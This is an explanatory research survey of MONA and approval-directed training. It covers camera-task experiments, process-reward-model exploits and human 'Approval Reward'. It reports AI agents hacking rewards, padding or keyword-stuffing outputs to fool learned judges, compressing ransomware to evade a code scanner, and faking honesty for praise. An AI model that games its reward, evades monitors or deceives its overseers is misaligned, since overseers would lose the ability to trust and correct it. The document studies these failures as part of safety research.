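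The overseer could also ask the market whether she would endorse how the agent earned its score if she knew all the facts. But before the bets can be paid out, somebody has to investigate what happened and give a verdict. If the hack would fool the investigator too, well-informed traders will bet on a favorable verdict.

A forecast still has one advantage over a rating given afterwards. Filan imagined an AI that makes chemicals, one of which leaves the overseer woozy and pleased with everything. Lindner thought the overseer would be suspicious if a simulation showed her taking the chemical and then giving a high rating. If she rated the AI only after taking it, her judgment would already be impaired. A forecast has this advantage only if she can see what leads to the rating, so a market price alone wouldn't be enough.

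### Approval with random errors

An overseer who relies on her own forecasts will often be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues simulated these errors in the camera task by adding random noise to the exact approval, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation that they varied.

With exact approval, being one step closer to finishing the task adds only 0.01 points, the penalty for one step. In one version, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.9, 90 times as large, so an agent that looks just one step ahead can easily go the wrong way.

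The noisier the approval, the further ahead the agent had to look to perform well. But even with a lot of noise, the agent usually pushed in one box and didn't hack when the researchers chose the right horizon. Poor forecasts therefore mainly made the agent less competent, and a somewhat longer horizon restored much of that competence.

The agent avoided hacking better with no approval than with very noisy approval (noise of 0.9). Perhaps the random errors sometimes gave high approval to positions in which a box blocked the camera, whereas with no approval every position got zero.

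These errors were unrelated to the rewards of hacking. The frozen model's errors were more harmful because it rated too highly exactly the summaries that made the hack work. The noise test is therefore reassuring about an overseer who makes careless mistakes, but provides little evidence about one whose mistakes all favor the same hack.

### Heath's reproduction and learned approval

In most real tasks, nobody can calculate exact approval, so developers would have to train a model to estimate it. Heath, an independent researcher, tried this in his extension of the camera experiment. After rerunning the version that calculates the best action for every position, he built a set of interchangeable approval signals for the same training program. They included exact approval, noisy approval, deliberately mistaken approval, and approval from learned models.

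For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers on example actions from recorded episodes. One estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, and the other the probability that it was hacking. The approval for an action was the first probability minus the second. An action with a 60% chance of being part of intended behavior and a 10% chance of being part of a hack would get 0.5. In some versions he also calibrated the classifiers, adjusting their probabilities to match how often each behavior occurred.

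The table compares his best learned model with the original results.

| | Ordinary RL | MONA with exact approval | MONA with the best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | About 88% |

The figures for ordinary RL and exact approval come from data the original team released, not from new training runs. They confirm the team's reported results, but they aren't an independent replication of its neural-network experiment.

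The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also accomplished little. Its average true score was −0.363. Since each step subtracts 0.01 points and a box adds 1, this implies that an average episode lasted about 48 of the 50 steps allowed. Most of the time, the agent apparently moved around until time ran out.

Its training lasted only 1,536 steps, or about 31 full episodes of 50 steps each, compared with 20,000 episodes for a million steps. Heath's longest run, at 3,072 steps, covers about 61. An agent that rarely gets a single box into the hole is unlikely to discover a hack that requires two, whatever its approval signal rewards.

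Heath acknowledges that with more training, the agent might have learned the intended behavior, or it might have found mistakes in the classifiers and started hacking. He also says that the learned approval may have been too weak to teach any coherent behavior, in which case the absence of hacking is not evidence about MONA. To find out, he would need to train agents with ordinary RL, exact approval and learned approval on the same large compute budget and repeat each run several times, whereas he ran most of his configurations only once.

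Even with longer training, one of the classifiers would still need examples labeled as hacking, so someone must be able to recognize the hack. That is easy with a blocked camera, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize the hack. If developers could label hacks reliably, they could also penalize them in ordinary RL. A more relevant test would train the approval model on the judgments of an overseer who doesn't know about the hack.

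### What happens when agents train against learned judges

Researchers have trained much larger judges for language models, mostly to improve reasoning rather than to test MONA. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, so it could serve as a source of approval. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested three such models for mathematics. Language models trained against them reached nearly perfect scores while the accuracy of their answers stagnated. About 43% of the gain in reward came from changes in style. The study also found 100-token sequences that raised the score of faulty reasoning above 0.9.

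One-step training wouldn't prevent this, because a convincing style raises the score of the step it appears in. It might prevent some of the exploits in *ScalePRM* (2025), which trained process reward models without access to correct answers. When the reward gave 40% of its weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution, the language model learned to add more and more steps. A one-step learner gains nothing by raising an average over the whole solution, though it could still add a needless step if that step scored well.

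In another version of that experiment, the model attempted the problem, failed, and then appended a different, already solved problem. The judge gave the whole response full marks. If developers treat the response as one action, this is a single-step hack, and the remedy is a better judge or a stricter format.

Developers can also use a general-purpose language model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimizer that rewrote an agent's instructions to improve the judge's ratings of the agent's explanations. The judge gave extra weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer had the agent begin every explanation with a meaningless stock passage full of them, and the ratings rose.

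The researchers had adjusted this judge until it agreed with human labels in 80% of cases on a set of 15 code directories, but on the full set of 54 repositories, agreement was 51.9%. A developer who checked the judge only on the cases used to adjust it would have greatly overestimated how well its approval matched a person's, even before an agent began to exploit the difference.

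## What the method costs in capability and how a stronger overseer might help

When Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, he noted that such an agent can perform only as well as its own ability or its overseer's allows, whichever is lower. Suppose Arthur, the agent, plays chess for Hugh, the overseer, and sees that giving up his queen wins the game. If Hugh would consider the move a blunder even after long thought, Arthur predicts a low rating and plays something else, whereas a goal-directed player that saw the win would take it. If Hugh would recognize the winning move but Arthur can't see why it works, Arthur has no reason to predict a high rating, so he misses it too.

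But Hugh only has to recognize good moves, not find them himself. How much capability the design loses therefore depends on how much better people are at judging plans than at inventing them, and on how much AI assistants can improve their judgment.

### AlphaGo's move 37

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate what MONA would give up with a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its March 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Top players at first took the move, the 37th of the second game, for a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. The researchers think MONA would have had great difficulty finding it, if it could have found it at all, because an overseer couldn't have foreseen how useful it would be.

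Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks people judged the move better than that. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and he thought about it for a long time when he came back. Commentators found it unusual and didn't consider it clearly the best move, but they seemed to understand the idea. Filan finds better examples in Go openings, where programs have overturned much of what people believed. A person may not see the point of such a move until she plays out the next ten moves and finds that her natural replies don't work. But ten moves is not far to look ahead in a game of about 200.

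Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can do at least as well as imitating an expert. Suppose the approval for a move is the expert's chance of winning if she took over right after it. The agent can always choose the move she would have played, so it never has to accept a lower chance than that move gives. The table shows invented chances for three moves.

| Move | Chance of winning if the expert plays on | Chance of winning if a much stronger player plays on |
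|---|---|---|
| The move the expert would play | 50% | 60% |
| A move she overlooked | 56% | 63% |
| A deep opening move | 42% | 70% |

An imitator plays the first move, while the MONA agent plays the second. Because the MONA agent can make a small improvement at every turn, it may end up considerably stronger than the expert. It doesn't play the third move, whose value depends on follow-up moves the expert wouldn't find. An agent trained with ordinary RL could learn to play that move, because it would also learn the follow-up moves. The proof assumes exact approval and perfect optimization, so we can't tell from it how much an agent would improve in practice.

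Filan proposed an experiment to find out. A Go program would be trained on approval from another program about as strong as a 5-dan amateur, to see how far it surpasses its overseer. A 5-dan amateur is a good player but much weaker than a professional. Filan doubted that such an overseer would rate move 37 highly, though a top professional of 2016 might have. David Lindner liked the idea and suggested also having a team of experts debate each move before rating it. Lindner expects that a Go program trained this way could become significantly superhuman but still miss some exceptional moves.

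MONA is unnecessary in Go, however, because the rules define winning exactly, so a strategy that wins is a good one even if it baffles people. In a task with a flawed reward, a baffling strategy may score well because it is brilliant or because it has led to a situation that the reward's designers never considered. Farquhar and colleagues point out that people can't always tell which, and MONA gives up both kinds of strategy.

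### How much the overseer has to foresee

Richard Ngo considers the loss of capability a serious handicap. In ordinary RL, the supervisor only has to recognize a good result, and training finds the actions that lead to it. AlphaGo's reward, for example, depended only on who won. In one-step training, the supervisor has to predict every mechanism that she wants the agent to learn to use. Ngo thinks AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer to build if its developers had first needed to know why each of its moves was good. Speeches are likewise easier to judge after the audience has reacted, and business ideas after somebody has tried them.

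He concludes that the supervisor has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. He accepts that the handicap is smaller for an agent that only proposes high-level ideas, such as scientific theories. It is also smaller when a plan takes decades, because nobody can train an agent on results that take that long to arrive. Rohin Shah made the same point about long plans in his reply. Someone has to forecast their effects, and Shah would rather leave this to a person with AI assistance than to an agent whose idea of a good outcome nobody can yet trust.

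Lindner responds that judging ideas is much easier than inventing them. He often reads a student's research proposal and thinks somebody should definitely do it, although he would never have come up with it. He therefore expects that an agent trained on his ratings could become a much better researcher than he is, and one trained on the ratings of better researchers would improve further. He doesn't claim it would match what ordinary RL could achieve with a correct reward, but he hopes it would be good enough for work such as automating alignment research, with much less risk.

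This advantage varies by field. A reader of Steven Byrnes's essay on approval-directed agents suggested that the most brilliant people tend to go into mathematics, because others can check their work, and avoid philosophy and long-term strategy, where good work is hard to recognize. If so, an overseer's approval would be least useful for philosophical and strategic decisions, which are the ones people most need help with.

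The agent can also help the overseer by explaining its plan. Christiano's scheme with a proposer and a challenger depends on such explanations, but he thought it would be hard to train systems to give them. In his example, an agent flies a drone, and training it on how well the drone flies is far easier than training it to explain to a person why one particular motor adjustment was right. His demanding standard for success was that an approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that people can automate by other means, at little extra cost.

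Collecting ratings also costs money, and Lindner expects that it will usually cost more than one-step training saves on computation. However, his team found that MONA agents sometimes explored more efficiently. Good first steps are easier to discover when they earn their own score, and the agent then spends more of its training continuing from them.

Developers could reduce the number of human ratings they need by training a model to give the approval. Heath, whose agent with learned approval got little done, concludes that training such a model is now the main engineering problem. The model needs enough foresight to make the agent competent, and it must not reward the agent for hacking.

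### Strengthening the overseer with earlier agents

Christiano's remedy is to build more capable agents gradually and to use each generation to help judge the next. In the shop, this could work as follows:

1. The owner begins with a simple agent whose proposals she can judge alone, such as which display to put by the door. The agent learns from her ratings.
2. She then trains a somewhat more capable agent and uses copies of the earlier one as assistants. If the new agent proposes opening a second shop, one assistant checks the lease and another compares the sales forecast with the first shop's records.
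3. A challenger about as capable as the new agent looks for faults in the proposal and earns a high score for an objection that the owner finds useful. If the proposal leaves out a rent increase in the third year, the challenger gains by telling her.
4. She weighs what she has heard and rates the proposal. Once the new agent is trained, it becomes one of her assistants, and she starts again with a more capable agent.

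The owner and her assistants together only have to stay slightly ahead of the agent she is training at the time, provided it has no relevant information that they lack. She therefore never has to judge an agent far more capable than she is, but she does have to approve of each step up and be able to recognize a real improvement.

Shah's answer to Ngo's demand for a more intelligent supervisor is to give the overseer assistants. An agent trained this way could surpass any unaided person without surpassing a person with assistants. It would still be worth training because it would be faster than the assisted overseer. Ngo considers such assistance an important area of research, but doesn't see why the overseer should use it to give approval instead of rewards for ordinary RL.

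When Christiano published the detailed scheme, he wrote that developers could already program it but that it would perform worse than the best existing methods in most areas. He thought making it work might change it beyond recognition. As far as he knew, nobody had studied whether overseers could use one generation of a learning system to understand the next. His two main concerns were that the need for human understanding would significantly reduce performance, and that people are fallible and can be manipulated.

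### Approval-based amplification

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyzes a version of this remedy called *approval-based amplification*. Hubinger writes M for the model in training and Amp(M) for a person who can consult M while answering a question. Developers train M to maximize the approval of Amp(M). As M improves, it helps the person judge better, and training continues with her new ratings. Hubinger adds a second aim of reducing the probability of catastrophe as Amp(M) estimates it. In practice, one approval score can cover both aims.

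He compares this with *imitative amplification*, in which M learns to give the answer that Amp(M) would give. With unlimited training, M would behave like an enormous tree of people consulting one another, so its safety would depend on what those people do. In the approval version, the tree also contains models. M seeks the approval of a person who consults an earlier model, which learned to seek the approval of a person consulting a still earlier one, and so on. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee that M is safe, because developers would have to understand all these models, and any of them might have learned to win approval without deserving it.

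He also asks whether the method could compete with less cautious ones. *Training competitiveness* means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could train a system this way without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* means that the finished system could do what people want from advanced AI.

Hubinger thinks training a model on approval could work better than training it to imitate people, in two ways. If judging an answer is easier than producing one, ratings may teach the model more than a measure of how far its answer differs from a person's. The model may also come up with ideas that no person would have had. But it may also learn to offer bad ideas that sound convincing. People would notice if these ideas failed quickly, but if they took years to fail, the method would seem more capable than it was.

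The same uncertainty affects the overseer, Amp(M). If M learns to be more helpful, Amp(M) becomes a better judge. But training M to win a person's approval also rewards it for fooling her, so M may become more likely to hide facts or make its inner workings harder to inspect.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes doesn't expect any system built by Christiano's iterated methods to be powerful enough to add much to the dangers of superintelligence or do much to reduce them. He thinks such systems would at most be part of the background, like internet search engines.

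Byrnes gives his reasons elsewhere, partly in a post arguing that a system can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. His essay on approval-directed agents describes a separate problem, which he credits to Abram Demski and which would affect such agents however developers built them. A learned model of the overseer's present judgment evaluates the AI's ideas. Suppose an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a term Byrnes made up. The overseer doesn't know what this means, so the model can't evaluate the idea either. An AI limited to ideas she already understands won't invent much.

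Christiano's design partly addresses the problem of an overseer who doesn't understand an idea, because the agent predicts how she would rate it after long thought and with help from her assistants, who could explain unfamiliar terms. This works for a finished proposal, when somebody has time to explain it, but less well for the billions or trillions of passing ideas that Byrnes expects a capable AI to evaluate. The predictor would have to estimate her informed opinion of nearly all of them, and it would have the least evidence about the ideas most unlike anything she had rated.

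### Looking M steps ahead

Developers don't have to choose between one-step training and ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent optimizes over the next M steps and approval covers everything after that. With M = 2, the score for the present action is

r(s₀, a₀) + E[ γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + A(s₃, a₃) ].

The first three terms are the rewards for the current step and the next two. The last term is the overseer's approval of the step after those, which represents the rest of the task.

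Discounting shrinks later rewards but never removes them completely. With γ = 0.9, a reward 12 steps away still counts at 28% of its value. With M = 5 and no discounting, rewards up to five steps away count fully and the reward 12 steps away is ignored.

Rewards beyond the cutoff can still affect the present action indirectly. With M = 5, the score for the present action doesn't include a reward eight steps away. But three steps from now that reward will be within range, so it influences how the agent learns to act then, and those later actions affect the score for the present one. Farquhar and colleagues say the results are hard to predict, though probably less harmful than optimizing for the distant reward directly.

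In the camera task, where an agent could block a camera and then score twice, developers would have had some room for error in choosing the horizon M. Lindner told Filan that even with noisy approval, any horizon from roughly 5 to 15 steps produced the intended behavior. Worse approval narrows this range by raising the lower end, while the upper end stays about the same.

A longer horizon usually makes an agent more capable, but not always. In the researchers' counterexample, looking two steps ahead instead of one leads the agent onto a much worse path, while looking ahead to the end leads it back to the better one. The one-step agent does well only because the better path also happens to start well. Lindner said that ruling out such cases would require assuming that plans with terrible long-term results rarely look good at first. Filan suggested assuming that rewards change gradually from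 one step to the next, so that the second year of a plan predicts the tenth better than the first year does. Lindner preferred this to his team's own ideas, but the team had not found a set of assumptions it was happy with.

### How large a step should be

The choice of M matters little if the agent can do serious damage in a single step. Many tasks have a natural step, such as one turn of a conversation, but Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping steps safely below the size at which the agent could cause unacceptable harm. That may allow long steps for a weak agent, but a strongly superhuman one may need very short steps, and nobody knows how short they would have to be.

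Lindner recommends the longest step within that limit, because longer steps give the agent more room to find good strategies. Developers would have to work out how quickly a model could do something irreversible and test how accurately their overseers judge steps of different lengths. Assistants who help the overseer judge longer stretches of work would therefore allow longer steps.

In a discussion of the MONA paper, Shah illustrated this with an agent that uses a computer. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking "Menu" when the agent should click "Book" to reserve a table. At the next step she would see the mistake and approve of going back, and then probably approve the right click. The agent would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. Shah suggested letting each step cover about 100 clicks or similar actions, and showing the overseer the immediate result before she rates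 it. This relaxes the rule against basing approval on results, but he thought it seemed safe and would prevent many silly errors.

### When the researchers would use MONA

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the systems of that time with MONA, because those systems could do only limited harm and people could probably detect and correct reward hacking before it became catastrophic. The researchers recommended better monitoring first.

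They expect this advice to stop working as systems become more capable. In their example, an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send out ransomware, and a program that scans outgoing code catches it. If developers then train the agent on the scanner's verdicts with ordinary RL, it may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent has no reason to learn this unless compressed code looks better to the overseer. The researchers compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive.

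They would consider MONA necessary, though not sufficient, once people can no longer count on detecting and correcting dangerous hacks. They suggest assuming that point has been reached if models appear able to copy themselves and spread. They might use MONA earlier to protect an especially important safety property if even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

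A critic in the same discussion questioned whether developers would have enough reason to accept the loss of capability that comes with MONA. The critic argued that developers who can see the harm from long-term optimization can try to fix it directly, while those who can't see it may not know that they need MONA. The critic also doubted that AI systems used to speed up safety research would have problems that developers couldn't see. One of MONA's developers replied that switching to MONA might measurably improve an agent's work before anyone understood what had been wrong with it.

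## Pride and imagined approval: a human version of the rule

Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who dismisses Christiano's training schemes, argues in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that people follow something like the approval-directed rule when they act out of pride. At the Astera Institute, he studies *brain-like AGI*, a hypothetical AI that would reach human-level intelligence by learning much as the brain does. If a motive works in human brains, something similar might work in such an AI.

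Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who takes pride in being honest. He claims that such pride goes back to at least one person whom Alex greatly admires and who values honesty. He calls this person Hugh, like Christiano's overseer. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. If the trick worked, the real Hugh would be impressed later. But as Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan feels bad right away, so Alex drops it, even if he is sure it would succeed.

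The imagined Hugh judges a plan before it can change anyone's mind, as Demski wanted the present overseer to do. Byrnes thinks the example shows that this arrangement is compatible with powerful general intelligence, because people have both.

### How the brain might reward approval

Byrnes attributes Alex's feelings to an innate drive he calls *Approval Reward*. As he describes it in *Social drives 2* (2025), people feel pleasure when their friends and idols seem to feel good about them or what they are doing, and displeasure when those people seem to feel bad about it. Imagining such a reaction has the same but weaker effect.

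It isn't obvious how a brain could contain such a drive. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and a part that follows rules fixed by the genes, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part produces rewards, but everything Alex knows about Hugh is stored in the first, as unlabeled learned patterns. The genes can't contain a rule about Hugh, so the reward system needs some other way to detect that he is pleased.

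Byrnes proposes the following steps:

1. Alex sees a face, hears a voice or just thinks of someone. Innate detectors, and learned predictors that extend them to thoughts, signal that he is thinking about a person.
2. For a fraction of a second, this signal cuts off attention to Alex's own bodily state. Any idea of a feeling that is active in his cortex at that moment therefore belongs to his picture of Hugh.
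3. Another predictor translates that idea into a signal of pleasure or displeasure. It learned to do this from Alex's own feelings, but now it is reading how Hugh seems to feel.
4. An innate circuit turns the signal into a reward. If Alex regards Hugh as a friend, Hugh's apparent pleasure feels good to him and Hugh's displeasure feels bad. If he regards Hugh as an enemy, the effect is reversed. The reward is larger when the encounter feels important.

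These steps don't depend on whether Hugh's feelings are about Alex. According to Byrnes, the circuit responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact with you or calls for your attention, and that person is usually thinking about you then. Alex therefore learns to want Hugh to think well of *him*. When the circuit responds to people who are thinking about something else, it produces ordinary compassion.

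Real praise is much more rewarding than imagined praise, but Alex can imagine praise whenever he likes. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if a typical person did so 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. Byrnes once wondered why he always wanted to reread his blog posts after someone important to him complimented them. He concluded that he was imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

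Much of this is conjecture. Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors that learn from them, and feels "pretty good" about the brief reading of other people's feelings. He calls the circuit that produces the reward speculative and at best oversimplified. Nobody has identified the cells that would mark someone as friend or enemy. Experiments have found that rats free trapped companions only if they feel friendly toward them, which fits the proposal. But Byrnes points out that a simpler mechanism could also explain this, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

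Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes another explanation of why people keep to norms, which is that they have psychological machinery dedicated to learning the rules around them, following them and punishing those who don't. On that view, Alex could refuse to lie because he has absorbed a rule against lying, without imagining what Hugh would think. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in everyday cases like Alex's, since both predict that he will feel bad about the trick.

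### How this differs from predicting ratings

Alex's imagined Hugh resembles the predictor in an approval-directed agent, but Alex learns it differently. If Christiano's agent learns from examples, it fits its predictor to ratings the overseer has entered. Hugh never rates anything for Alex. On Byrnes's account, the labels come from Alex's own pleasure and displeasure, and the rest comes from what Alex has learned about Hugh and about people in general. Alex can therefore have a clear sense of how Hugh would react to a plan that nobody has proposed to him.

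Alex can also be wrong about Hugh. Byrnes notes that what counts is whether Alex *believes* that Hugh values honesty. If the real Hugh lies all the time, Alex may never find out. Here the mistake does no harm, but the same kind of mistake would push someone toward cheating if he admired an honest person and took him for a clever cheat. Predictions of approval can be wrong even when they are learned without ratings.

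Approval Reward also influences Alex less than predicted approval influences Christiano's agent, which bases its choices on nothing else. The imagined reaction makes a plan more or less appealing to Alex, but so do hunger, curiosity and the prospect of money.

This may be why the human version doesn't make people as limited as their idols. Byrnes imagines a string theorist who takes pride in acting as Jesus or some cartoon character would want. Neither could judge an idea in string theory, but they only influence how he behaves as a researcher, and other motives drive the physics. An AI could perhaps avoid losing capability in the same way, but the imagined judge would then never check most of its ideas, and its safety would depend on the other motives as well.

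### Pride and the pursuit of status

Some writers, such as the economist Robin Hanson, explain much of human behavior as an effort to gain prestige. On that theory, Alex is honest because a reputation for honesty will be useful. Byrnes thinks prestige matters, but he thinks the theory is slightly wrong about the motive. He says that when you bring a friend good news, her happiness is rewarding in itself, and it is incidental that she may like you better afterwards. In *Social drives 2* he calls this a minor dispute, because both theories predict nearly the same behavior.

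They differ when honesty brings no advantage. Suppose Alex has made a mistake at work that Hugh will discover only if Alex tells him. The scores in the table are invented.

| Alex's options | Hugh's later opinion of Alex | Imagined Hugh's reaction to the plan now | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit the mistake | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Hide the mistake | 9 | −5 | 4 |

Alex would hide the mistake if he cared only about what Hugh will think of him, but he would admit it if he followed only his imagined Hugh. Byrnes believes that Approval Reward gives people both kinds of desire. If Alex gives them equal weight, he admits the mistake.

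Byrnes supports the existence of the second kind by pointing to people who stand by a principle when they are confident that nobody will ever know, or even that the people they care about most will despise them for it. This matters for AI because an AI that wanted as much admiration as possible could get it by brainwashing people. Byrnes's follow-up, *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), is written partly as a debate between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist argues that nobody who wants to live up to a cartoon character tries to brainwash the character, because it doesn't exist. The pessimist replies that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have the hero compliment them, which the optimist dismisses as very uncommon.

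It may be uncommon because people gain little from it. A commenter on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (Byrnes, 2025) suggested that our inner judge is hard to fool because we can't edit our own minds, and wondered whether an AI with Approval Reward would modify itself to get more of the reward. An AI whose imagined Hugh objected would have a reason not to. But it might make such a change gradually, with each small edit acceptable to the Hugh it imagines at the time.

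### People who deceive those they admire

People sometimes lie to those they idolize, and Byrnes concedes in a footnote that Alex may trick Hugh if other considerations outweigh the imagined disapproval. In the table, hiding the mistake would score highest if it also saved Alex a bonus worth more than 2 points to him. Byrnes claims only that imagining Hugh's disapproval makes Alex less inclined to trick him. That is enough to show that the mechanism exists, but an overseer who has to rely on an AI would also need to know how strong it is.

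Sometimes Approval Reward may not push people toward what others would approve of at all. According to *Social drives 2*, Alex won't feel Hugh's disapproval if he avoids thinking about Hugh, comes to see him as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuades himself that Hugh wouldn't mind. Each of these spares Alex an unpleasant feeling, so Approval Reward itself gives him a motive to do them. Byrnes thinks something similar happens when powerful people surround themselves with flunkies, because they can choose their company and people who approve of them are pleasant to be around. He also suspects that sociopaths feel little or no Approval Reward.

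Byrnes spent a long time wondering whether even honest people are just afraid of getting caught. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures being found out. That picture might still deter him for a while even when discovery is practically impossible, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside would stay nervous despite knowing that it can't get out. But the pessimist in his follow-up argues that an AI with growing power and experience would find plans in which it couldn't imagine getting caught, and then nothing would deter it.

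The optimist replies that fear of being caught doesn't explain how Byrnes behaves. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident that he is right. He wants to protect his picture of himself as honest and correct. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in a certain way. His evidence is his own introspection, though he has never had that kind of power and says he may not be typical.

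### What would correct the imagined Hugh

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, raised a different objection in the comments on Byrnes's essay. If imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback corrects it. If Alex slowly comes to imagine a Hugh who forgives small lies, he may never notice the change, because a dead or fictional mentor, unlike a living one, can't tell him that he has misunderstood.

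Dai also couldn't think of anyone working in philosophy or long-term strategy whose main motive was the imagined approval of a fictional or historical figure. He thought most of them want the approval of living people. Byrnes answered that if a few people sometimes act out of this kind of pride, then brains are capable of it, and he can try to learn how. He isn't much interested in what people mainly do. He compared himself to the Wright brothers, who learned a lot from soaring birds but built a plane that didn't look like a bird.

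That reply supports his choice of example but doesn't solve the grounding problem. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has a pessimist and an optimist debate a version of it. The pessimist argues that pride needs occasional contact with real people who might really disapprove, because people start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for 30 years and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also suggests that if people do need such contact, engineers might find out why and build an AI that doesn't need it.

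Byrnes sees a problem whether or not an AI keeps adjusting its sense of good and bad to fresh reactions from people. If it does, new technology or some other change will eventually put it in situations where those reactions no longer match what its designers intended. If it stops adjusting, it will go on learning about the world until the old lessons no longer mean what they once did. He finds both outcomes unacceptable but leans toward continued adjustment, since that is how people already live.

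Continued adjustment would answer Dai's objection, but it brings back part of the problem that the imagined Hugh was supposed to solve. If the real Hugh's reactions change the imagined one, then a successful deception changes him too. Suppose Alex lies once and the unsuspecting Hugh is delighted. Alex's brain now links a lie with Hugh's pleasure, and the next lie may feel a little less appalling.

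### Whose approval an AI would seek

Another commenter on the essay pointed out that people seek approval from whole groups they identify with. If thousands of copies of an AI worked together, each might come to care about the other copies' approval instead of humans' approval, and their values could drift as a group.

Byrnes's later proposals offer a partial answer. Programmers could choose whose approval the AI finds rewarding by using software that recognizes particular people on video. He remarks that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire. Programmers could also tune the AI's innate detectors to human faces and voices, as he thinks evolution did with ours.

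However, he acknowledges that these detectors are only a starting point. Some people see bees as automatons until their friends start caring about bees, and then they care too. He also thinks we come to admire people who share our enthusiasms. By that reasoning, an AI that enjoyed solving hard problems might come to admire whoever solved them best, which could well be another AI.

### Building it into an AI

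Byrnes offers no plan for building an AI that works like Alex. He ends his essay by asking whether the human example can solve Demski's two problems and lead to a safe AI, and answers that he doesn't know. When a reader took the essay as a proposal, he replied that it contained no plan for alignment and that he didn't have one. In a comment on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he wrote that he had strong concerns that Approval Reward wouldn't work in an AGI, but no proof that it couldn't.

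Byrnes's follow-up sketches how this might work in an AI. The AI would need to recognize human emotions, and its programmers would have to find its concepts of them and connect them to the reward. It could learn some of this from videos. Byrnes notes that a detailed model of human emotions would help, but nobody has one. To acquire Approval Reward, the AI would also have to interact with people who react to it, for instance by solving a problem and hearing someone say "great!".

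In the same work, Byrnes comes to doubt the route that the story of Alex and Hugh suggests. An AI that starts out wanting Hugh's approval has to learn from experience what earns that approval. Hugh will sometimes approve of honest behavior and sometimes of behavior that only looks honest, and these cases have only his approval in common. Byrnes expects an AI to learn to *seem* honest more easily than to *be* honest. An AI that learned only to seem honest would be an ordinary status seeker, willing to lie for praise.

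Byrnes prefers a route that begins with something the AI enjoys for its own sake. A person who loves wine may come to admire other wine lovers and then take pride in being a connoisseur. Byrnes hopes that an AI that hates being confused and loves understanding things could similarly come to take pride in finding the truth and telling people about it. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous about honesty himself. Such an AI would tell people things they didn't want to hear. Byrnes thinks an assistant in Christiano's style would be worse and harder to build, and his pessimist expects its wish to be helpful to turn into flattery. The truth-seeking AI is his favorite of the approaches he has considered, but he also says he hates it and expects it to fail.
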